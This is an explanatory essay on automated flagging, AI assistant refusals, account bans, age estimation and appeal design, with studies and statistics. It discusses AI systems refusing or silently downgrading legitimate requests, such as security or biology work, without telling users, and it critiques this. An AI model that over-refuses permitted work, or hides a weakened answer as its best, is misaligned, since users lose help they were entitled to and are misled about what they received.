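The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, warns against assuming bad intent on thin evidence. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the best response for all of them. It says Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. It also says Claude must not give a deliberately weakened answer while implying that this is its best. That rule doesn't cover a classifier that sends the request to a weaker model before Claude sees it.

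In its published approach to the Gemini app, Google says answers should not make assumptions about the user's intent or judge their point of view. Its policy guidelines mostly list harmful content for Gemini to avoid, and give much less detail on how to refuse than the other two companies' documents do.

All three companies accept appeals against account suspensions. OpenAI takes them through customer support, and Google lets people sign in to a disabled account to appeal. Anthropic also requires people to log in, which could be difficult for someone whose account was stolen, even if the thief's messages caused the ban. It lets banned users export their data, with restrictions for some violations. If Anthropic pauses an organisation for unusual activity, a member can request a review with one click. But Anthropic sets no deadline for answering appeals and does not promise to identify the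 messages that led to a ban.

### Switching models and restricting expert work

In September 2025, people who had chosen OpenAI's GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their more emotional messages. The head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said that the company was switching models one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* repeated the commitment to name the model in October, when the company began using a newer model to answer messages that showed signs of acute distress.

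A truthful answer is of little use to people who don't know to ask the question. OpenAI had a reasonable motive, since a banner saying "You seem distressed" could make a user feel worse, but it could have put the model's name beside each answer without mentioning distress.

Anthropic was more open about a filter for much more serious dangers. When its classifier for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons stopped a chat with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic told the user that its safety filters had flagged the chat and that these filters sometimes paused safe chats. The user could continue with an older model that posed less risk. If a company can disclose a change of model when a chat is flagged for these weapons, it is hard to see why it should be hidden when the chat is about an ordinary security question.

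Security researchers often need the same information as attackers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, it sent requests that looked like risky security work to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI warned in its documentation that this could affect legitimate work, and it let people verify their identity to regain access or report a mistake. At first, though, only some versions of the product displayed a notice of the switch, so programmers using other versions might have wondered why the answers had got worse.

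By August 2026 OpenAI offered approved security defenders two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to its *Changelog*. Most defensive work starts with Blue. Anthropic has also exempted some vetted customers from its biology filters. These schemes let a company rely on evidence from outside the conversation, which is much better than guessing from a few sentences. They help hospitals and large security firms most. A student or a volunteer who maintains free software may have an equally good reason to ask but no employer to vouch for her.

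### Published error rates and appeals

Anthropic has published error rates for its weapons filters. In tests it described in early 2025, the filters reduced the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A version from January 2026 refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, one message in 2,000. It would stop someone who sent 20 typical messages a day about once every 100 days, and would probably stop a virologist far more often. Because this harm is rare, most of the messages the filter stops are probably harmless, as with filters for other rare harms.

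Anthropic's figures for banned accounts are harder to interpret. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 and 690,000 for the first half of 2025. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, more than 16 times the figure for the same months a year earlier.

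| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The jump in successful appeals could mean that Anthropic's systems were making more mistakes, or that its staff had become more willing to correct them. The 42,000 reversals were 0.4% of the bans in that half-year. If the other bans had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million people would have lost their accounts by mistake.

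The true number is probably well below 1.2 million, because people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. Anthropic also bans accounts created from countries where it does not offer Claude, and many of those people may not bother to appeal. But some innocent people give up, and staff may not have answered every appeal by the end of June. Anthropic could give a much better estimate by investigating a random sample of bans and reporting the results separately for each reason for banning.

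The Digital Services Act requires some of this information, but Anthropic reports under it only for certain features of Claude.ai.

### When software takes an adult for a minor

In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT users are under 18, using signals such as the account's age, the times of day the person is active and the age they have given. If the system classifies someone as probably a minor, or can't determine whether they are, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. An adult can remove the limits by taking a selfie for Persona, a company that checks identities. YouTube introduced a similar system in the United States in August 2025 and accepts a selfie, a credit card or government identification.

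Treating users of uncertain age as minors is reasonable, because the restrictions are fairly mild and an adult can remove them within minutes. But on a service with 100 million adult users, an error rate of 1% would wrongly restrict a million adults. Each would have to correct the company's mistake by handing over a photograph or identity document that they might prefer to keep private.

Selfie checks also work worst for young adults. In tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2024, a leading program misjudged people's ages by about three years on average. A 19-year-old may therefore fail the selfie check and need a document as well. Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18, so an adult could lose her account because of a similar mistake.

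The notice should make clear that the user's age is an estimate: "We have turned on teen settings because our software estimates that you may be under 18. It is sometimes wrong. You can confirm your age here." Without this explanation, a novelist whose AI assistant suddenly refuses to help with a murder scene might think the company objects to her book.

### Wrongful bans for child exploitation

In July 2025 the BBC reported that Instagram had wrongly accused people of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation and banned them. A man in Aberdeen lost more than ten years of messages and photographs, and said he had lost sleep over the accusation. A student in London lost an account through which he had begun to earn money from his art, and worried that the ban might appear in a future background check. Their appeals failed, but Meta, which owns Instagram, restored the accounts soon after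 the BBC contacted its press office.

More than 100 people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, and over 27,000 signed a petition about its automated moderation and appeals. These numbers don't show how many bans were wrong, because some complaints may have been false and many wrongly banned users probably never complained. Meta admitted that an error had suspended Facebook groups but denied a wider problem with personal accounts. In South Korea, the chair of a parliamentary committee said that Meta had acknowledged possible wrongful suspensions there. It is troubling that a journalist's email succeeded within hours after formal appeals had failed.

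An earlier case shows that a user may not get an account back even after the police clear him. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infected groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. Google's software flagged the images, and the company closed his account and reported him. Its notice referred to "harmful content" that might be illegal. According to The New York Times, the police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. He lost his email, his photographs and his phone number, which Google also provided.

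The method of detection affects how likely such a mistake is. A hash match compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so a new family photograph should rarely match. A classifier estimates whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse, and can wrongly flag a medical photograph. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases, in the first half of 2026. Hash matches produced 84% of them, and a classifier for new images produced 13%.

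These reports are only suspicions. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained police figures on 4,192 referrals that Ireland received from the centre in 2020. Police confirmed that about 20% were abuse material and found that about 11% were not abuse material. Most referrals fell into neither group.

US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material, and they can't wait to hear the suspect's side when a child may be in danger. But a trained person can check a classifier's result before the company sends the report. The company can also write a more useful notice than Google's, such as: "Our software marked a photo you uploaded on 2 June as possible child abuse material. We have closed your account while a specialist reviews it. If there is a medical or other explanation, please tell us here." This identifies the photo without sending it back. The company should leave out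 anything that investigators ask it to withhold.

Threats of violence are another reason for a company to contact the police. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that trained staff would review conversations in which someone seemed to be planning to hurt others, and might refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 but decided the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. Companies will be tempted to report much more after a disaster like that, which would send police to the homes of more people who were writing thrillers or venting about an ex. Someone should therefore read the surrounding conversation before making a referral.

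### Experiments on removal notices and refusals

A notice that only links to the rules may be worse than no explanation. João Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) asked 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal to judge the removal of an online comment. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm had removed it, and whether the notice gave no explanation, a link to the community guidelines or a specific reason. The link reduced people's trust and sense that the outcome was fair. People also considered the algorithm more transparent than the human moderator, especially when there was no explanation. So a company has little to gain from disguising an automated removal as a human decision.

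Shagun Jhaver and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 people whose posts had been removed by moderators on Reddit, a network of discussion forums, and more than a third did not understand why. In a separate study of 32 million Reddit posts, the researchers found that people who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed, and that explanations from bots seemed to work about as well as those from humans. This study was not an experiment, so other differences between forums that explain removals and those that don't may account for the results.

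In a field experiment on Twitter, Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico (2022) tested a prompt that asked people to reconsider a potentially offensive reply before posting it. Users who saw the prompt cancelled 9% of these replies and revised 22%. They also posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a comparison group. The prompt left the decision to the user, so anyone the software had misunderstood could still post their reply.

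Mustafa Mikdat Yildirim and colleagues (2021) sent public warnings to people who had used hateful language and who followed an account that Twitter had recently suspended. The experiment covered about 4,300 users. A single warning reduced hateful language by up to 10% over the following week, and the most polite versions reduced it by 15–20%. The effect had faded a month later. The reduction was modest, but it suggests that courtesy doesn't make a warning less effective when the recipient really did break a rule.

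Fewer studies have examined refusals by AI assistants. Mingqian Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 480 people evaluate responses to requests that a model might refuse. Answers that gave general information but left out the dangerous details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's actual motive made little difference. OpenAI had adopted a similar approach, which it calls "safe completion", in September 2025.

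Satisfaction is an unreliable measure here, because someone who doesn't notice what is missing may be content. A partial answer needs a sentence explaining what the assistant left out. None of these studies tested whether the notice helps a misjudged person get the mistake corrected, which is what matters most to her.

### One request and three replies

Mina Okafor, a hypothetical office manager, looks after the computers at a small dental clinic. After finding strange entries in the booking system's log, she asks an assistant a question that a thief could ask in the same words: "Can someone get into this without a password, and how would I check?"

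The assistant might accuse Okafor: "You are trying to break into a computer system. This violates our policies and has been reported." It has no evidence for the first sentence and probably can't know whether the second is true. She may stop asking about security altogether while an intruder is still in the system.

A silent downgrade would be more polite but possibly more harmful. The assistant might reply, "Use a strong password and keep your software up to date," as if it had nothing more to offer. Okafor would follow the advice, believe the clinic was safe and have no reason to appeal.

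An open reply could be: "I haven't included steps for testing the login because your question resembles requests for help getting into other people's systems. I may have misread it. I can help you work out what the log means and close off access while you check. What do the entries show? If you need to run the test yourself, you can apply for verified access. You can also report this as a mistake here."

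This reply is consistent with OpenAI's rule against asking about intent because it asks about the log, not Okafor's motives. Her answer will help the assistant give better defensive advice whether or not she is telling the truth, and the riskier steps still require verified access. If a classifier blocked the assistant's answer, the company should use a fixed message instead, since the assistant can't explain a decision it did not make. The reply should offer an appeal only if somebody will read it.

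### Whether clarification teaches evasion

A silent downgrade, like a ban hidden from a spammer, can keep an attacker from learning that a request looked suspicious and rewording it. But a determined attacker can discover the downgrade by comparing answers from two accounts. Okafor almost certainly won't do this, so the secrecy works best on people it wasn't meant for.

A rough calculation shows when telling users about a flag is worth the risk. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 requests and 5% of the flags are right, so 500 requests are harmful and 9,500 are harmless. Suppose telling users also helps half of those with harmless requests get what they need, but lets an extra 10% of the harmful requests succeed. Then it helps 4,750 people and lets 50 more harmful requests succeed. Silence would be better only if the average harm from each of those successes were more than 95 times the average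 benefit to each person helped.

The harm is unlikely to be that large for many everyday requests, since people can often find the same information with a web search, but it could be for help with a weapon that could kill thousands. In that case, the company should still tell the user about the block, but it should not suggest how to reword the request, and it should direct people with a legitimate need to verified access.

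In either case, the company should withhold the classifier's score and the exact words that triggered it, just as a bank withholds its thresholds. It can also watch for accounts that submit many versions of a blocked request. But people also rephrase their questions when they feel misunderstood, so someone should read the conversation before the company bans an account for repeated rewording.

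## Running an appeal that can correct mistakes

Suppose Joan sends in her ferry receipt, but the official who reads her reply overlooks it and ends her benefit. She can appeal, but her chances depend largely on rules the agency has already written, beginning with who has to prove what.

### The burden of proof

Lawyers divide the burden of proof in two. The party with the burden of production has to supply evidence, and the party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is inconclusive. It is fair to require Joan to supply some of the evidence, since she has the receipt. The agency should carry the burden of persuasion, because it made the accusation and chose the software that prompted it.

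This matters most to people who have no documents. In the earlier payslip example, 14% of the claimants in Joan's score band had moved abroad, and 3% of those and 60% of the rest could produce a recent payslip. If a claimant can't produce one, the chance that she has moved is

(0.14 × 0.97) ÷ [(0.14 × 0.97) + (0.86 × 0.40)] = 28%

An agency that ended the benefit of everyone without a payslip would be wrong about 72% of them.

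Huang and Grote point out that a person who contests a decision has to find the error herself, whereas developers and deployers have to show that the model is reliable in general. Since she has far less information than they do, the deployer should lose the appeal when its records are missing. Stewart proposes such a rule for deployers that have not kept the version of the model that made the decision. Some guilty people would win because an agency lost a file, but the agency can prevent that by keeping its records.

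Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body certified under the EU's Digital Services Act, may decide for the user by default if a platform does not send it the disputed content within 30 days. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), 72% of its decisions in the year to March 2026 were defaults. Its decisions do not bind the platforms, so a platform loses little by sending nothing. The same rule would work much better for a tribunal that could order an agency to resume payments.

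### The evidence needed to start a review and to win it

Huang and Grote's lower standard for starting a review is evidence of a serious possibility of error. Joan meets it by writing "I came home by ferry", because a reviewer can check that with the ferry company. In a score band where 86% of flags are wrong, every case has a serious possibility of error, so the agency should review any decision on request. A platform that makes millions of decisions a day could reasonably ask people for a sentence explaining what it got wrong.

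The standard for overturning a decision should depend on the harm each kind of mistake does. If the aim is to minimise expected harm, a reviewer should uphold an accusation only when the chance that it is right exceeds

harm of a wrongful penalty ÷ (harm of a wrongful penalty + harm of a wrongful acquittal)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, which lawyers call the balance of probabilities. If wrongly ending a family's benefit is three times as harmful as wrongly continuing it, the threshold is 75%. If a false entry in a shared fraud database is nine times as harmful as a missing one, it is 90%. These ratios are value judgements, and managers should write them down so that others can dispute them. Joan would win under any of these thresholds, because her payslips alone bring the chance that she has moved down to 0.8%.

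An organisation can also ask for evidence it does not need. HHS OIG (2022), the inspector general of the US health department, examined refusals by the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, which mostly cover people over 65. It found that insurers had refused some treatment for lack of documents when the patient's file already contained enough. Before asking Joan for anything more, a reviewer should check her file and write down which doubt the new document would settle.

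### Deadlines and payments during an appeal

People should have a long time to appeal, and the organisation should have a short deadline for responding. The Digital Services Act gives users six months to complain to a platform. Stewart would give people 30 days to ask for access to the system that assessed them, which is tight for someone who has just moved house or needs to find an adviser. Taxpayers whose returns the IRS archived and who later proved their identity took 18 months on average to do so. The deadline for appealing should run from the day the person receives the evidence, and the organisation should accept a late appeal if there is a good reason.

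UK law gives organisations a month to answer a challenge to an automated decision. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, and a family with two children would miss about £417 in child benefit if payments stopped for that long. One solution is a separate track for urgent cases. In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers had 14 days to decide an ordinary request for treatment but 72 hours if waiting could seriously endanger the patient, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF. A benefits agency could use the same approach for anyone who can't pay for food or rent.

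If the agency misses its own deadline, it should resume the payments until it decides. It should also not collect a disputed debt during an appeal. Michigan did this when it took Grant Bauserman's tax refund. While the appeal is open, the agency should not send the accusation to anyone new, and should tell those who already have it that the person disputes it.

### Stewart's proposal for evidentiary rights

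Joan can respond to a missing flight record, but some explanations give a person nothing to check. Stewart describes a loan applicant who learns that a lender refused her because of a short credit history and high debts relative to her income. She understands the decision but can't verify the figures, compare her treatment with that of similar applicants, or test whether a correction would change the result.

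Stewart therefore proposes "evidentiary rights" to do all three without a lawsuit. The person could submit up to 50 altered versions of her case to a copy of the system. The system would return a score, a margin of uncertainty and a percentile rank, but would not reveal its code or training data. The deployer would have to provide the version that made the original decision and keep its logs for three years.

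In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old engineer named Maria scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. Crossing the threshold this way, or rising by more than 15 percentile points, would give her grounds for appeal. The employer would then have to justify the difference, and an adjudicator would decide whether the reason was good enough.

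Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 have ended:

| Access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The gap is very large, but Stewart says it is almost certainly due to selection. Lawyers decline cases they can't prove, and plaintiffs with strong cases are more likely to win access. The coding may also have widened the gap, because Stewart recorded borderline cases as partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is also a sign of a strong case. At least three of the ten failures without access were disputes between drivers and Uber or Lyft that arbitration agreements kept out of court, so more evidence might not have helped.

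Eight claims failed even though the claimants had access to evidence. Six of those were against online platforms, which US law shields from liability for much of what their users post. The cases are most useful for identifying what can block a claim, and they do not show how many more people would win if they had access to evidence.

### The objections of gaming, privacy and cost

Stewart argues that 50 queries are too few to map a system with dozens of inputs. That is probably right, but a thief may need to learn only one number, such as a payment limit. Each query can halve the range of possible limits, so 20 queries would find any limit below £1 million to the nearest pound. Stewart accepts that fraud systems are different and would let only licensed representatives test them, after a delay. This restriction is sensible, but there is no profession of licensed representatives yet.

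Privacy is another reason to limit queries, because comparisons with similar applicants can reveal those applicants' personal information. A deployer can reduce this risk by giving totals, such as "we refused 40 of the 200 applicants with debts like yours."

Stewart points to credit reports, which Americans dispute about 8 million times a year at a cost of $5–10 per dispute, or $40–80 million in total. Testing would probably cost more per case, because deployers would have to keep old models working and someone would have to pay the representatives. Many people would also need help. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows everything about her own life but not which part of it is relevant. They propose caseworkers who, like a good doctor, would know what to ask.

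For most flags, a deployer can provide the useful part of this cheaply. Joan needs a copy of the records and one test to see whether having a return journey on file would clear the flag. Staff can run the test for her. Wider testing is worth the expense when someone suspects discrimination, or when every record is accurate but the score still looks wrong.

### Who should review the case

The reviewer should at least have taken no part in the original decision, but a mistake can still survive if both people learned it from the same manual. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, note that a platform's second reviewers share the policy, training and tools of the system they are checking. If the agency's manual says that a missing return flight means someone has left the country, a second official will probably reject Joan's appeal for the same reason as the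 first.

An outside reviewer can catch that kind of error. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent body, so a sick patient doesn't have to file another appeal. Insurers in two other US programmes face no automatic outside review, and they reverse fewer of their refusals when patients appeal. According to KFF, the inspector general suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers review first appeals more carefully because they expect an outside check. That is plausible, but the programmes also differ in their patients and rules.

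Reviewers also need time. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals in an e-commerce business and found that reviewers took an average of 4.9 investigative steps in the cases they overturned and 2.0 in the rest. The sample is tiny, and reviewers may have had to document more before reversing a colleague's decision. Still, a target of two minutes per appeal will probably lead reviewers to uphold most decisions.

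The reviewer and the person appealing should have the same file, apart from anything the organisation has good reason to withhold. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes the Digital Services Act's statement of reasons as the most developed existing example of a record that must contain set details for each decision. A benefits agency could keep the same details for each case, along with the recorded values, their source and the model version.

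### Reviewers who defer to the system

A reviewer with plenty of time may still trust the computer too much. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. In Poland, job centre staff could change a computer's profile of an unemployed person but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group.

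Other studies are more encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, probably because they could see other information about the family. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found in three Dutch experiments that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The risk of deference therefore depends on the task and on what else the reviewer can see.

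One remedy is to hide the score until the reviewer has formed a view. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they relied on an AI system, including asking for their own answer first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, though people liked them less. But in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022), those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

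Hiding the score can therefore make decisions worse when the system is usually right. In Joan's score band the system is usually wrong, so the agency risks little by hiding her score at first. Her reviewer should read the records and her reply, then write a provisional conclusion before seeing her score of 74. If the score changes the reviewer's mind, the reviewer should record which fact it led them to notice, because the score itself is not new evidence about where Joan lives.

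The agency can measure how much reviewers defer to the system by mixing old cases that it knows were wrongly flagged into their ordinary work. If reviewers uphold the flag in 30 of 100 such cases, the appeal process is missing about 30% of errors of that kind. Nobody should act on the reviewers' decisions in these test cases, and reviewers should know that the agency uses them.

### Which appeals people find fair

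When Henrietta Lyons and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithmic decision, people preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They considered human review with participation the fairest. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) tested these features separately with 267 people and an imaginary loan. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did, so people may want a human reviewer mainly because they expect a person to listen to them.

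Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) tested several appeal designs for social media moderation, and none made the decision seem fairer than having no appeal. Many participants objected to the rules or to automated moderation itself, which an appeal about one post could not change.

In an online experiment, *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) found that getting a good result affected people's fairness ratings more than learning that the algorithm was strongly biased against some groups. An agency that grants more appeals will therefore get better ratings in surveys of appellants, even if its process has not improved. It should compare ratings from people who received the same result, and pay most attention to those who lost.

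### How often appeals succeed

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed against 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, the EU's out-of-court bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

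Most moderation decisions go unchallenged. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million records of decisions that eight platforms published for the second half of 2025. They found faults in the data from all eight, so comparisons between platforms need caution.

Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases in which it saw the content. Most of these cases were complaints about posts that a platform had left up. The rate was 52% for posts a platform had removed and 35% for suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but got enough material to review fewer than 150 of them. If it had counted its default decisions as reversals on the merits, its overall rate would have been 88%.

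US health insurers publish how often they reverse refusals of prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs from the insurer before treatment. These refusals aren't fraud flags, and staff make some of them without any software, but the data on appeals against them are unusually good. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers appeals from 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after a hospital stay.

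| Decisions | Appeals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Online platforms in the EU, first two years of the new rules | 165 million | 30% |
| Removed posts, Appeals Centre Europe | Nearly 600 reviewed | 52% |
| Suspended accounts, Appeals Centre Europe | Fewer than 150 reviewed | 35% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% of refusals | 81%, fully or partly |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025, non-urgent requests | Not reported | 67% |
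| Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, 2025, non-urgent requests | Not reported | 47% |
| Plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, 2025, non-urgent requests | Not reported | 43% |
| Nursing facility admissions, Medicare Advantage, June 2024 | 18% of refusals | 95% |

The drop for Medicare Advantage between 2024 and 2025 may not be real, because the later figure covers only the largest insurers and weights them by enrolment. A reversal may also mean that the patient's doctor sent a missing document, in which case the refusal could have been reasonable at the time.

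### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People who appeal are not typical of everyone flagged. Suppose a system produces 10,000 flags, of which 6,000 are wrong. If 5% of the wrongly flagged people and 2% of the correctly flagged people appeal, reviewers will receive 300 justified appeals and 80 unjustified ones. If they reverse 80% of the justified appeals and 5% of the unjustified ones, they will reverse 244 flags. That is 64% of the appeals and 2.4% of all flags, although 60% of the flags were wrong.

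The 64% is close to the truth only by coincidence. A much better system could produce exactly the same appeal figures:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong flags | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged people who appeal | 300 (5%) | 300 (30%) |
| Other people who appeal | 80 (2%) | 80 (0.9%) |
| Flags reversed | 244 | 244 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 64% | 64% |
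| Share of all flags reversed | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| True error rate | 60% | 10% |

Nobody could tell the two apart from their appeals. System B might just have a clearer letter, so that more innocent people respond.

HHS OIG had experts review a random sample of 250 Medicare Advantage refusals from one week in June 2019, and found that 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Patients appealed 7.5% of refusals that year, according to KFF, and roughly 80% of appeals succeeded, so insurers reversed about 6% of all refusals. Using the success rate of appeals as the error rate would therefore give about six times the audited figure, while using the share of all refusals reversed would give less than half of it.

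Appeals can still show that a system is worse than its owner says. Agarwal and colleagues treat successful appeals as a minimum number of errors. If D is the number of decisions, R the number reversed, ε the share of reversals that were themselves mistaken, and b the error rate the deployer promised not to exceed, the deployer has broken its promise whenever

(1 − ε) × R ÷ D > b

If the deployer of System A had promised an error rate of no more than 2%, the 244 reversals would disprove this unless more than 18% of the reversals were themselves wrong. In the example, only 4 were. The test requires no assumption about who appeals. But a reversal should count only if the flag was a mistake on the original evidence, which excludes a flag that was reasonable until Joan sent her payslips. A low number of reversals would not show that the deployer had kept its promise, because it could have rejected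 good appeals.

Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the Digital Services Act does not define "accuracy", so a platform could count every decision that nobody overturned as accurate. By that definition, System A would be 97.6% accurate, although only 40% of its flags are right. A platform can correct for this by investigating a random sample of flags, including those nobody appealed.

### What to do after a reversal

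Restoring Joan's payments corrects the decision, but the record that caused it still shows a flight out and no flight back. The agency should send her evidence to the border ministry and ask it to correct or annotate the record. If the ministry can't, the agency should mark her claim so that the system does not flag her again for the same journey. It should also relabel her case in any data it uses to train a new model, which might otherwise learn to flag people who travel by ferry.

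Next, the agency should write to everyone who received the accusation, ask each of them to confirm the correction, and give Joan the list. The correction should also cover records that affect later decisions within the same organisation. When Appeals Centre Europe found that a Romanian TikTok user had not broken the rule on hate speech, it recommended restoring the content and removing the "strike" from the account. TikTok did so. If the strike had remained, another mistaken flag might have counted as a repeat offence.

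The agency should then pay Joan her arrears, with interest, and cover any costs the suspension caused, such as overdraft charges. If people have to prove every loss, few will be paid, as happened at HMRC, which had compensated only 51 claimants by April 2026. An automatic £50 for each of the roughly 14,000 eligible families whose payments HMRC suspended would have cost about £700,000, or just over 1% of its estimated savings. Anyone with larger losses could still claim more. The agency should also apologise to Joan and state plainly that she did nothing wrong, in a letter she can show to a landlord or employer.

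Finally, staff should find out why the mistake happened and look for other people it affected. A pattern can point to a cause, as the nursing facility refusals show. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. HHS OIG was concerned about the people who had not appealed and recommended fixing the initial reviews.

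In System A, only one wrong flag in 25 leads to a successful appeal. If ten successful appeals involve ferry journeys, and people wrongly flagged over them appeal and win as often as everyone else who is wrongly flagged, about 250 people were wrongly flagged for that reason. The agency should search its closed cases for the other 240 or so, check their records and restore what it took without waiting for them to appeal.
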